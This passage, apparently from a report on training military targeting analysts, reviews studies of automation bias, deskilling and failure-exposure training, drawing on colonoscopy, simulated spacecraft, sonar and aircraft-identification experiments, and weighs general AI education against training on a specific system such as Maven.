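Skills that carry over can still fade once software does the work. Researchers describe people who supervise a task instead of doing it as "out of the loop". They lose track of the situation, which makes them slow to step in. Over time, they may also lose the ability to do the task themselves. For example, an analyst who looks only at the boxes the software draws will miss a launcher that has no box. After a year of working this way, the analyst might not find the launcher even when searching for it.

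Rosen and Anderson-Samways warn that targeting staff could lose skills this way, but no one seems to have published measurements of it. The closest evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for growths called polyps. AI tools mark possible polyps on the live video, much as Maven marks possible launchers.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 doctors at four Polish centres who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. In late 2021 the centres began using AI on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before this change and the three months after it. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a polyp that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before the change and 22.4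 percent of 648 patients after it. The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The number of advanced adenomas found per patient hardly changed.

The schedule determined which patients were examined with AI, so the doctors could not keep easy patients for the days without it. But the comparison with the earlier months was not randomized, and other things had changed. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more rushed or tired. Osmani also doubts that people with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months and suggests they may only have changed their habits. Replying to van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) and other critics,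 Budzyń and two co-authors called the study hypothesis-generating. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, found no other direct evidence that AI had reduced clinicians' unaided skill.

A Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), had a different result. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI, and measured the share in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

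| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using the AI than before. The AI had helped the less experienced doctors while they used it, but it had no clear lasting benefit or harm.

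The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. They also cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less across the screen when AI was on. Doctors who have started waiting for the AI's box could keep waiting on days without AI, then return to searching the screen fully once the AI is permanently removed.

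The Norwegian trial is too weak to rule out lasting harm, though. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 colonoscopies or fewer in the last phase. The experienced doctors found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a longer study, considers the evidence reassuring. But that study followed doctors for three years, and Pedersen and colleagues note that ordinary practice over that time could hide a loss of skill.

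Analysts might lose more skill than the doctors did, because a doctor using AI still has to guide the camera through the whole bowel, whereas a Maven analyst can skip the unmarked parts of an image. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with the AI switched off and separate records of performance with and without it. A targeting unit could do this by hiding the AI's boxes on its test images and counting how many launchers each analyst finds. If an analyst's score drops but recovers within a few sessions, the cause was probably a habit of waiting for boxes. If it stays low, the analyst needs to relearn how to search.

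## What being told about failures and practising with them achieves

An instructor can prepare operators for a tool's mistakes by warning them that it sometimes fails, by telling them how often it fails, or by having them work with it while it fails (failure exposure). Failure exposure takes far more work than a one-sentence warning, because someone has to find or stage the errors, record what each trainee does and explain what they missed. Most of the evidence on whether the extra work is worthwhile comes from the group at the Berlin Institute of Technology whose students supervised a simulated spacecraft's life support.

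### What a warning leaves undone

Most versions of the group's automated aid raise alarms, diagnose faults and recommend a repair. Students can check the diagnosis by clicking on gauges and graphs, which each stay visible for ten seconds. They also have to log the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond to a communications check, so checking the aid competes with other work.

Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 students to find faults by hand and then gave 42 of them an automated aid that diagnosed the faults. They told these students that the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid's first 18 diagnoses were right and the next was wrong. Eighteen of the 42 students (43 percent) followed the wrong diagnosis. Only one of the 14 who worked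 without the aid misdiagnosed the same fault.

While the aid was right, the students still looked at an average of 93.5 percent of the readings they needed. Of the 18 who followed the wrong diagnosis, 11 had looked at every reading needed to see that it was wrong. Those who followed it spent no longer on each reading than they had when the aid was right, while those who caught the error slowed down. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect. An analyst could likewise zoom in on every box as instructed and still forward the timber truck.

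Every student with the aid received the warning, so the experiment cannot show how many would have made the error without it. The results do show that people can still make many errors after a clear warning given the same day. The Berlin result is a good reason to use a simulator to test the Patriot soldiers' belief that the Army's warnings had eliminated their automation bias.

### Practice with missed alarms

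In a 2008 experiment, Bahner and colleagues tested whether practising with an aid's failures adds anything to a warning about them. All 24 students spent a session learning to find faults by hand, and were told that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. They then trained with the aid on ten faults. For half of the students, the aid raised no alarm for two of them. These students wrote down every fault they noticed, and after each 20-minute unit the experimenter told them how well they had done. The other half saw the aid handle all ten faults correctly. The researchers later excluded one student who had not followed instructions.

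The test lasted 100 minutes and included 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the 10th or 13th and misdiagnosed the 14th.

| | Warning only | Warning and practice with missed alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while the aid was silent | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Omission error at the first missed alarm | 80% | 18.2% |
| Omission error at the second missed alarm | 22.2% | 18.2% |

Each group had only about a dozen students, so one person shifts a group's percentage by roughly ten points. Even so, chance would rarely produce a gap as wide as the one at the first missed alarm (p < 0.01).

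The gap closed at the second missed alarm because the students who had only received a warning improved. They had apparently learned from one real failure what they had not learned from the warning. In the simulator, a fault that nobody deals with eventually pushes a reading far outside its normal range, which gives the student a chance to notice the aid's mistake. But a launcher that a detector misses stays unmarked, so an analyst will learn from that failure only if someone who knows the launcher was there points it out.

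### When the aid fails in a different way

Practising with missed alarms did not help students reject the aid's wrong diagnosis at the end of the test. Overall, 74 percent of the students followed it, in almost equal proportions in the two groups. By then the aid had twice failed to raise an alarm during the test, so even the students who had trained with a perfect aid had recently seen it fail. That experience did not make them suspicious enough of what the aid told them when it did raise an alarm.

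Checking habits made more difference. During the first nine faults, when the aid was right every time, students who later caught the wrong diagnosis had looked at 89 percent of the relevant readings, compared with 49 percent for those who followed it. Practice with missed alarms had not built this habit, since students with and without it looked at about 60 percent of the relevant readings. Checking was not always enough, because about a fifth of the students who followed the wrong diagnosis had seen all the evidence against it.

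Conversely, the group's 2006 study found that practising with wrong diagnoses made students more careful about diagnoses but not about times when the aid reported nothing.

In another experiment, 45 people trained for three and a half hours on a similar simulated plant, with an aid that was fully reliable, one that missed faults or one that misdiagnosed them. A week later, all of them faced both kinds of failure in a three-hour test. Those who had practised with missed faults were still very likely to accept a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also caused many more errors than missed faults did.

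Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include failures of every function the aid performs. For Maven, that means analysts should practise with at least launchers the detector misses and boxes it draws around harmless objects. An analyst who had practised only with missed launchers might search unmarked ground well but still accept boxes around timber trucks.

It is less clear how finely instructors need to divide failures into types. In the experiments, practice with failures in one of the aid's jobs, raising alarms or diagnosing faults, did not carry over to the other. The experiments did not test whether an analyst who has practised on mislabelled timber trucks would also catch a mislabelled lorry carrying pipes. Until someone tests this, it makes sense to vary the errors within each job as well, much as Hawley recommended for Patriot crews.

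### How long one failure protects

In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues studied what happens when an aid fails once and then works properly for a while. All 88 participants were engineering students, and all received the usual warning. For half of them, the aid's first diagnosis was wrong. It then gave either 5 or 20 correct diagnoses before a final wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final error | Followed the final error: warning only | Followed the final error: warning and an early failure |
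|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.4%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

The totals are the best evidence that a single failure can reduce commission errors, but nearly all of the difference comes from students who met the final error after only five correct diagnoses. Among those who met it after 20, the groups differed by only one student, three against two. These numbers are too small to show that the effect had worn off, but they also give little reason to think it had lasted two hours.

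Manzey and colleagues are more optimistic because the students' checking did last. In the two-hour sessions, students who had met an early failure went on looking at 97.4 percent of the necessary readings, compared with 92 percent for the others. Their trust in the aid dropped sharply after the failure and then gradually recovered, but their checking stayed almost perfect. They did not take significantly longer to decide, despite the extra checking. However, the first experiment had already shown that people can look at every reading and still miss the contradiction.

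The researchers stopped the simulation straight after the final error and questioned the students to find out what they had taken in. Of the 11 who had followed the wrong diagnosis, six had not checked everything they needed to. Four had looked at all the necessary readings but could not report them correctly. Three of these four remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much lower. Only one student knew that the readings contradicted the aid, and he could not clearly explain why he had followed it anyway.

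Lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey write in *Misuse of automation*, an earlier report on the same 88 students, that everyone had first passed a 45-minute test of finding faults by hand. An instructor who only counted how often trainees zoomed in would miss anyone who looked at the image without taking in what it showed. Asking trainees now and then what they saw would reveal the problem.

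### Telling operators the error rate

A stated error rate gives operators more information than a general warning, and a unit that has tested its detector can provide one in a few seconds. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, tried this on a task much closer to an analyst's work. Seventy people from a Canadian university, with an average age of 20, looked for mines in sonar images of the sea floor. In some blocks of images, software drew a rectangle around anything it classified as a mine. The researchers told all the participants that the software was imperfect and showed them examples of its errors. Before each block, they also told half the participants the software's false-alarm rate, which was 12 percent at one setting and 24 percent at the other.

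Both settings were right about 83 of every 100 images, but they made different mistakes.

| Out of 100 images, 50 with a mine | Lower false-alarm setting | Higher false-alarm setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mines marked | 39 | 45 |
| False alarms | 6 | 12 |
| Share of rectangles that were right | 87% | 79% |
| Share of unmarked images that contained a mine | 20% | 12% |

Participants who knew the false-alarm rate trusted the software more. They were about equally ready to report a mine at both of the software's settings, whereas the others reported mines more readily at the setting where the software did. But knowing the rate did not significantly improve their ability to tell mines from other objects. Participants averaged 81 and 82 percent correct with the software, and 84 percent without it once they had some practice.

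Knocton and colleagues regard the steadier responses as more appropriate reliance because the number of mines had not changed, but this may be too generous. At the higher setting, a rectangle was weaker evidence of a mine and an unmarked image was stronger evidence that there was none, so a well-calibrated person would have adjusted their response to each. A single measure of how readily people reported mines cannot show whether participants made these adjustments.

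The researchers' wording may have made the stated rate less useful. They told participants that the software would raise a false alarm on 24 percent of trials, but it did so on 24 percent of the images without a mine, which was 12 percent of all images. Anyone who took the statement literally would have expected twice as many false alarms as there were.

Even a correctly worded false-alarm rate is hard to use, because the share of alerts that are right also depends on how common targets are, as with the launcher detector in the quiet sector. If only 20 of 1,000 images contained a mine, 7 percent of the rectangles drawn at the higher setting would be right, instead of 79 percent. Knocton and colleagues suggest that future studies tell users the share of alerts that are right, which is closer to what an operator needs to know.

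People who know how accurate a system is may still not rely on it well. Participants in Carragher and colleagues' face-matching study knew the system's accuracy and still scored below it. In Shaw's drone experiment, accuracy figures combined with feedback brought trust closer to the drones' records. That study could not separate the effects of the figures and the feedback, but the two seem likely to work better together, because the figures give operators a starting point and feedback helps them learn which individual cases to doubt.

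### Newer experiments with AI tools

*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) tested five ways of introducing people to an AI tool for identifying melanomas in pictures of skin. The study divided a cross-section of 418 British adults into five groups. The first saw no examples of the tool's predictions, the second saw confident predictions, the third saw unconfident ones, and the fourth saw one of each. The fifth also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a picture could greatly change the prediction. Everyone then rated how much they trusted each of 15 predictions and how accurate they thought it was.

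The choice of examples made little difference. Learning about the tool's limits changed how people rated individual predictions compared with seeing no examples, though the effect varied with how the researchers measured it. Ratings did not get closer to the tool's real accuracy over the 15 cases.

Ventura and colleagues conclude that the cases people encountered mattered more than how the researchers introduced the tool. Each participant saw one of five sets of cases. On average, the set accounted for about 31 percent of the variation in the gap between participants' trust and the tool's accuracy, and the introduction added only 3 percent. But this comparison exaggerates the effect of experience. Someone who rates every prediction at 70 out of 100 would be perfectly calibrated on a set where the tool is right 70 percent of the time and off by 20 points on a set where it is right half the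 time, without noticing any difference between the sets. The set accounted for 6.4 percent of the variation in the ratings themselves, and the introduction for another 5.4 percent.

The participants also never learned which predictions were right, so they could not be sure when they had seen a failure. The study suggests that merely using a detector for a while will not make analysts calibrated, at least if nobody tells them how their decisions turned out. It did not test failure exposure with feedback.

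Staged failures might also put trainees off the tool. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 577 people in which 10, 30 or 50 percent of an AI tool's diagrams contained planted errors. People who saw more errors used the tool less. The researchers had expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but found no significant difference. A detector that misses a launcher in open desert might therefore put trainees off no more than one that misses a launcher in a snowy wood, though drawing diagrams is very different from checking targets.

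Using a tool less helps only if people reject its wrong outputs and not its correct ones. Encouragingly, the Berlin students who encountered an early failure followed fewer wrong diagnoses and were no slower to handle correct ones.

### Whether training can prevent automation bias

The most quoted conclusion on this subject comes from Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, which found that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions", in beginners or experts. The review also found that simple practice does not overcome complacency. Yet the 2008 paper on the Berlin experiments, which Manzey also worked on, calls experience of failures an effective countermeasure.

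The two positions are compatible if "prevented" means eliminated. The Berlin results strongly support the review on instructions, since 43 percent of students followed a wrong diagnosis soon after being warned to check for one. The review is also right that errors remain after training. Two of the 44 students who had met an early failure still followed the final wrong diagnosis, and about one in five of those who had practised with missed alarms still overlooked the first one in the test. But a fall like the one from 20.4 to 4.5 percent in students following the final diagnosis would be well worth having in a targeting cell, so the review is a poor argument against failure exposure. It does give good reason not to treat a trained operator as a sufficient safeguard.

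The review's explanation also suggests a limit to what training can do. Parasuraman and Manzey attribute both problems largely to attention, and find that complacency appears when other tasks compete with watching the automation. Training may persuade an analyst to give checking a higher priority, but it can't extend the 72 seconds available for each decision. If analysts know what to look for and still miss it when looking straight at it, the unit may have to give them fewer images.

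Professional experience reduces these errors but does not eliminate them. In the mammogram study mentioned earlier, 27 radiologists saw ten correct suggestions, which made the supposed AI look credible, and then 40 more, of which 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. Skill evidently helped, but even the very experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong, so the Berlin results are probably not due only to the use of students. The radiologists had not practised with a failing aid, so the study cannot show how much that would have helped. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 clinical review, recommends that doctors train in simulations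 with deliberately wrong AI advice, but it does not test the idea.

### From a two-hour test to a long shift

Failures in the Berlin experiments came much more often than they would for many analysts. In the test by Bahner and colleagues, the aid failed three times in 100 minutes. In the quiet sector described earlier, about one in 467 of the objects the detector leaves unmarked is a real target. At 72 seconds per object, an analyst who checked every unmarked object would find a missed target about once every nine hours. An analyst who checked only some of them could go weeks without finding one.

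The experiments were also short. Most tested students within hours of training, and the longest gap was a week. Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that experience with automation affects people over months and years at work. They found no significant difference in errors between students who had seen 5 correct diagnoses and those who had seen 20, but an analyst may see hundreds of correct boxes in a row. In the experiment with the week's gap, the differences in trust produced by the training disappeared during the test. The benefit may have lasted longer than the distrust, because how much people trust a system doesn't always match how much they check it. But a single session of failures at the start of a posting is unlikely to protect an analyst for a year.

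The advantage of practice over a warning is more likely to carry over to military work than the exact percentages. The effects of both would presumably fade with time, and there is no obvious reason why those of a warning should fade more slowly. More than one experiment, including the one with the week's gap, also found that practice with one kind of failure did not protect against another.

Frequent staged failures could also teach trainees the wrong error rate. A trainee who sees a detector miss two launchers in ten may expect it to miss 20 percent in service. If the real figure is much lower, the trainee may waste time searching for missed launchers at first, find none and then stop searching. Instructors could stage failures often enough to give useful practice and tell trainees how often the detector fails in service. Nobody seems to have tested this combination against either method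 alone.

A unit would find it difficult to measure the effect on its own analysts, because only the first failure comes as a complete surprise to each analyst. If 20 analysts received a warning and 20 others also practised with failures, error rates of 20 and 5 percent would mean four mistakes in the first group and one in the second, a difference that chance could easily produce. Several units would have to pool their results. They could mix images with known but unmarked launchers into ordinary shifts, weeks or months after training, and record who found them. The rest of the staff would need to know which images were tests before anyone acted on them.

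## Whether general AI education is enough or operators must train on the specific system

An army can give a general AI course to everyone who uses a tool like Maven, and most of the content stays true when the developers retrain a model or the unit moves to another country. Training on the specific system takes more work and may need repeating after each change. If general education were enough to make people rely on AI sensibly, an army would have little reason to pay for system-specific training too. The best evidence that general education might be enough comes from two linked experiments in which people identified aircraft.

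### What 9,000 people did with an AI's advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or to an enemy's. They had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds for each. In most test rounds, after answering, they received a recommendation from a supposed team member, either a human analyst or an AI algorithm, and could change their answer. The researchers randomized whether the recommendation was right, and described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained for the task or as still in testing.

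Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining familiarity with AI, knowledge of it and experience using it. They expected something like the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their understanding of it. They expected people with no background to ignore an AI's advice too often, people with a little to follow it too often, and people with a lot to strike a balance. The predicted chance of changing an answer after AI advice did rise and then fall as background in AI increased.

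| Measure of AI background | At the lowest level | At the peak | At the highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Taken at face value, the curve supports thorough general education but not short courses, because an afternoon's introduction to AI might take a soldier from the lowest level only as far as the peak.

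However, the curve counts every change of answer, whether the AI was right or wrong. Someone who changes 25 percent of their answers may be correcting mistakes or making them, so a fall to 16 percent is not necessarily an improvement. The paper's appendix is more useful because it counts only changes from wrong to right or from right to wrong. Among people who had done badly in practice, the share of these changes that corrected a mistake rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as AI background increased. Someone who guessed and then copied the AI would have scored about 50 percent. People with more AI background may also have differed in other ways, such as education, so the survey cannot show that knowing about AI caused the improvement.

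The right-hand end of the curve is partly extrapolated. The regression reaches 16 percent only at a background score of 1, but nobody scored above about 0.9, where it gives about 19 percent. Three quarters of participants scored below 0.32. Most participants also found the task very hard. They averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, and guessing would give 2.5, so they had good reason to consider advice from anyone.

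### West Point cadets and the public

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compared them with the 702 people in the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had been to university. West Point teaches all its cadets about AI and military technology, so the comparison is probably the closest anyone has come to testing general AI education on future officers.

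| | Cadets | Matched public |
|---|---|---|
| Average AI background score | 0.41 | 0.25 |
| Correct answers in practice | 77% | 52% |
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Rejected right AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The last two rows appear to be shares of all the easier rounds with AI advice, whether that advice was right or wrong. The AI was wrong in about half of those rounds. So when it was wrong, cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and the public about 18 percent.

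The figures for right advice are harder to interpret. If the AI was right in half the rounds, a figure of 45 percent of all rounds would mean that people rejected nine out of ten correct recommendations. The count probably includes people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in a first answer. If cadets started with fewer wrong answers, they had fewer chances to accept a correction, so they may have been more willing to accept one despite the near-identical percentages.

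Cadets also paid more attention than the matched public to what they were told about an adviser. They changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested as when they described it as still in testing, while the public changed theirs about as often in both cases. Asking how thoroughly a tool has been tested is the sort of habit a general course tries to teach, but it could not help the cadets here because the "extensively tested" advisers were no more accurate than the others.

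### Whether AI education explains the difference

The study had no untrained cadets for comparison, and the researchers say they cannot prove the academy's training caused the result. The two groups also differed in many other ways, including when they answered. The public answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had given many people regular experience of an AI that is often right and sometimes confidently wrong. The researchers think the three-year gap matters little, since the task had not changed and the average person still knows little about AI. But they concede that wider use of AI tools explains some of the cadets' higher background scores.

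The cadets were also much better at identifying aircraft. Someone who can see that the tail is the wrong shape can reject a wrong answer without knowing anything about AI. In the larger survey, people who got every practice round right changed their answers after AI advice about 18 percent of the time, compared with over 25 percent for those who got every round wrong. The cadets' practice scores make it hard to believe Horowitz and Kahn's assumption that the public would do this task much as military personnel would.

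Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin ran a regression on the easier rounds with wrong AI advice, controlling for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The cadets were still less likely to follow the advice, so their practice scores do not fully explain the gap, though five rounds are a rough measure of skill. But AI background did not predict who followed the wrong advice. If knowing about AI had protected the cadets, people who knew more should have made fewer of these errors. The cadets made only 20, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

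It is also unclear where the cadets fall on the earlier curve. The researchers place them further along it, towards good calibration. In the survey's raw averages, people changed their answers most at a background score of about 0.2, which would put the cadets' average of 0.41 well past the peak. But in the regression that controls for other differences, the peak is at about 0.42, almost exactly the cadets' average. Neither comparison is exact, because the researchers weighted the score a little differently in the two studies, but the curve is a poor explanation of why the cadets did better.

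Any of several other differences between the West Point cadets and the public might have made the cadets look more carefully at the pictures of aircraft. West Point selects its students, trains them to make decisions under pressure and sends them into careers in which misidentifying an aircraft could kill people. The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Just under half of the invited cadets took part, for a small amount of course credit.

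Neither experiment measured omission errors, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. The experiments also could not show a benefit from knowing a particular tool, because the researchers chose the AI's mistakes at random, which left no weak spots to learn. A real detector's mistakes tend to cluster, for example in snow or among trees, and the argument for system-specific training depends on those clusters.

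### The argument for system-specific training

The argument runs as follows.

1. Operators come to a new AI tool with trust that other systems have shaped.
2. AI tools, and versions of the same tool, fail in different places.
3. General knowledge about AI does not tell an operator where those places are.
4. Practice with a tool's weak spots improves reliance on it.
5. Operators therefore need training on the system they will use.

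Experiments on how trust carries over between tools support the claim about earlier trust. A lieutenant who leaves West Point in 2027 may never have used Patriot, but will have used chatbots and probably has views about AI in general, as the cadets did. On balance, the cadets disagreed that AI is more accurate than people, while the matched public agreed. Some studies have also found that a bad experience with one AI makes people warier of others. The argument for training does not depend on this claim, since an operator with no expectations would still have to find out where the tool fails. Earlier trust makes the training more urgent because a wrong first impression takes time to correct.

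### Where tools and versions differ

Maven has changed a great deal while keeping the same name. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of journalist Katrina Manson's book on the project, says that Maven's first algorithms searched drone video in Somalia in 2017. By 2018 others were searching text, photographs, security-camera feeds and footage from blimps. Developers began training models on satellite images in about 2020.

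Different sensors produce different kinds of mistake. In Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson explains that the first video algorithms processed each frame separately, so their marks flickered as they detected an object in some frames and missed it in others. The flicker irritated analysts, but it may also have helped them, since an object detected in only half the frames was presumably a doubtful one. A single satellite image has no flicker, so an analyst who had learned to distrust flickering marks would not have that clue.

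Terrain also affects how well a system performs. In ARI's example, a model trained on overhead images of Houston would do worse on images of Germany or Russia because the landscapes look different. Maven has gone from the deserts of the early campaigns to the South China Sea, as The Wire China notes in an interview with Manson. An analyst whose experience with it is in deserts knows very little about how it handles ships, waves and small islands.

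Maven's accuracy is hard to establish, even for its first months in use. Kraus writes that more than half of its detections in Somalia were wrong, even after the operators had begun to find it useful. This seems to contradict the earlier figure of about 80 percent accuracy a week into combat trials. The two figures may describe different months or algorithms, or one may measure the share of detections that were right and the other something broader. A new analyst who had heard only the 80 percent figure would have been badly prepared for a screen on which most detections were wrong.

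Two units can also run identical software and see different mistakes. A detector usually draws a box only when its confidence score passes a threshold. If it gives a half-hidden launcher a score of 0.7, a unit with the threshold set at 0.6 will see a box, while a unit with it set at 0.8 will have to find the launcher by eye. The first unit will also have more false alarms to dismiss. In the Canadian sonar experiment, changing this setting left the software's overall accuracy almost unchanged but doubled its false alarms and halved the mines it missed. Commanders may choose such levels themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, citing press reports, write that Israel's use of Lavender, which searches databases of suspected combatants, reflected the confidence levels its commanders accepted.

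Updates and changes of supplier also alter a tool. Google wrote some of Maven's early algorithms and left the project in 2019. Another company maintained them until Apple bought that company in early 2020 and stopped the work. Analysts may have noticed only a different pattern of boxes. Even an improved version might lead analysts to check less and miss more of the errors that remain. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which the West Point study cites, reported that people make more automation-bias errors with an aid that is constantly accurate than with one whose accuracy varies.

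The way a tool presents its advice also affects how people use it. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 46 doctors answered medical questions alone and then with help from a language model. When the model cited a source that seemed to support its answer, doctors who had been wrong accepted its correct advice 77 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent otherwise. But doctors who had been right resisted its wrong advice only 35 percent of the time when it cited such a source, compared with 92 percent otherwise. The doctors themselves judged whether a source supported the answer, so some may have found a source convincing because they already liked the answer. Still, the difference is large enough to suggest that two equally accurate tools could need quite different training if only one showed its evidence.

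System-specific training may be out of date before the trainees reach their posts, because the systems keep changing. XVIII Airborne Corps and its developers worked on a 90-day cycle. A sergeant who learned in March that the detector misses launchers under trees may be working in July with a version that finds them easily but fails on something else.

A unit can limit the damage by running the old and new versions on the same stored images and comparing the results. If the unit has already confirmed what the images contain, this takes little of the analysts' time, and they need to practise only where the two versions differ. Airlines similarly give pilots differences training on a new model. If the versions make the same mistakes, the old training still holds. The objection shows that operators need refresher training after some updates, not that a general course could replace training on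 the specific system. The objection is much stronger where updates arrive faster than anyone can test them. Operators then have no reliable list of weak spots to learn, and the most useful thing to tell them is that their version is untested.

### What general knowledge leaves out

A good general course would teach an analyst that a detector trained mainly on deserts may fail in snow. The analyst still wouldn't learn whether their own detector fails on all snow, only on snow under trees, or hardly at all because the developers added winter images last year. The analyst could ask, and people who understand AI seem to want such information. *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management* (2024) cites a study in which clinicians being introduced to a diagnostic AI wanted to know about its training data and known limitations before they saw its predictions for individual patients.

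A trial with doctors shows that general AI training can still leave people vulnerable to an AI's errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate an AI's answers critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult answers from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the answers to three cases. These doctors scored 73.3 percent on average, and the others 84.9 percent. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. About 70 percent of the participants consulted the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

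The trial shows that people can complete a fairly long course on AI, including how to judge its output, and still lose accuracy when the output is wrong. It does not show that the course was useless, because there was no group of untrained doctors for comparison, and the wrong answers might have done more harm without the course. It also does not show that training on ChatGPT's particular weaknesses would have helped, since the researchers planted the errors themselves.

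A more awkward objection is that an instructor cannot teach weak spots that nobody has found, and even a detector's developers can never be sure they have found them all.

The strength of this argument depends on how common the weakness is. Suppose a unit tests its detector on 200 images drawn at random from its own area. If a weakness affects one image in 100, the chance that the test includes at least one such image is 1 − 0.99^200, or 87 percent. If it affects one in 1,000, the chance is only 18 percent. To look for weaknesses, a unit can also test more images of snow, fog and woods than a random sample would include. Testing will therefore find most of the weaknesses an analyst meets every day but few of the rare ones, and it will probably not find a trick the enemy has yet to use.

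For those failures, operators have to rely on general knowledge of AI. They need to understand that a confident label can be wrong, that good test results apply only to the conditions tested, and that an unfamiliar kind of object should be checked again. The objection therefore shows that system-specific training can't prepare operators for every failure, and that they need general education for the rest.

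### Whether checking is a general habit

Operators may not need to know a tool's weak spots. An analyst who always studies an image before looking at the label, zooms in on every box and asks for a second sensor when in doubt should catch many kinds of mistakes, including ones that nobody has listed. Some researchers have proposed software that enforces the first of these habits by withholding the AI's answer until the user has analysed the case. The cadets may have shown this habit in the easier rounds, when they could compare the aircraft with a guide and usually believed the picture over the AI.

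This is the best argument for relying on general education, but it assumes that operators have time to check everything. Kraus quotes an officer in Manson's book who described rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." GZERO Media (2026), introducing an interview with Manson, likewise describes operators clicking through recommendations with little ability to question them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelling data with suggestions from an AI were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if doing so took extra effort, or if they had a more favourable attitude to AI.

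Knowing a tool's weak spots helps operators decide where to spend their time. Suppose an analyst has two hours to check 100 boxes drawn by a detector, or 72 seconds each. Tests show that the detector is reliable in open desert, where 80 of the boxes are, but not in woods, where the other 20 are. If the analyst spends 30 seconds on each desert box, four minutes remain for each box in the woods. An analyst with excellent general habits but no knowledge of this detector would have to give every box the same 72 seconds. Knowing the detector matters even more for the targets it misses, because nobody has time to search all the unmarked ground and the analyst must choose where to look.

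The Berlin experiments also suggest that practice does not build a general habit of checking. Practising with an aid's failures helped students more than a warning did, but only with the kind of failure they had practised on. Their caution did not carry over from one function of a tool to another, so it seems unlikely to carry over by itself from one tool to another.

The Berlin students, however, practised on the same aid that the researchers later used to test them. They might have done just as well after practising on a different aid that failed in similar ways, but nobody seems to have tested this. If that kind of practice works as well, an army could train all its operators on one good simulator with a detector that makes many kinds of mistake, whichever tool they went on to use. Practice on the real tool would still save operators time because they would know where to look, but the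 case for it would be weaker.

Maven's first months in Somalia are the closest thing to a field example. Special operations forces there found the software useless and disconnected it. According to Hendrix's interview with Manson, the project then sent someone who understood drone-video analysis to work alongside the analysts. This person encouraged them to try the algorithms again and adjust how they used them. They had to decide, for example, whether the software should mark a person with an open box or with a solid blob that might hide a weapon on their shoulder. Later, during a live raid, an algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom none of the analysts had seen.

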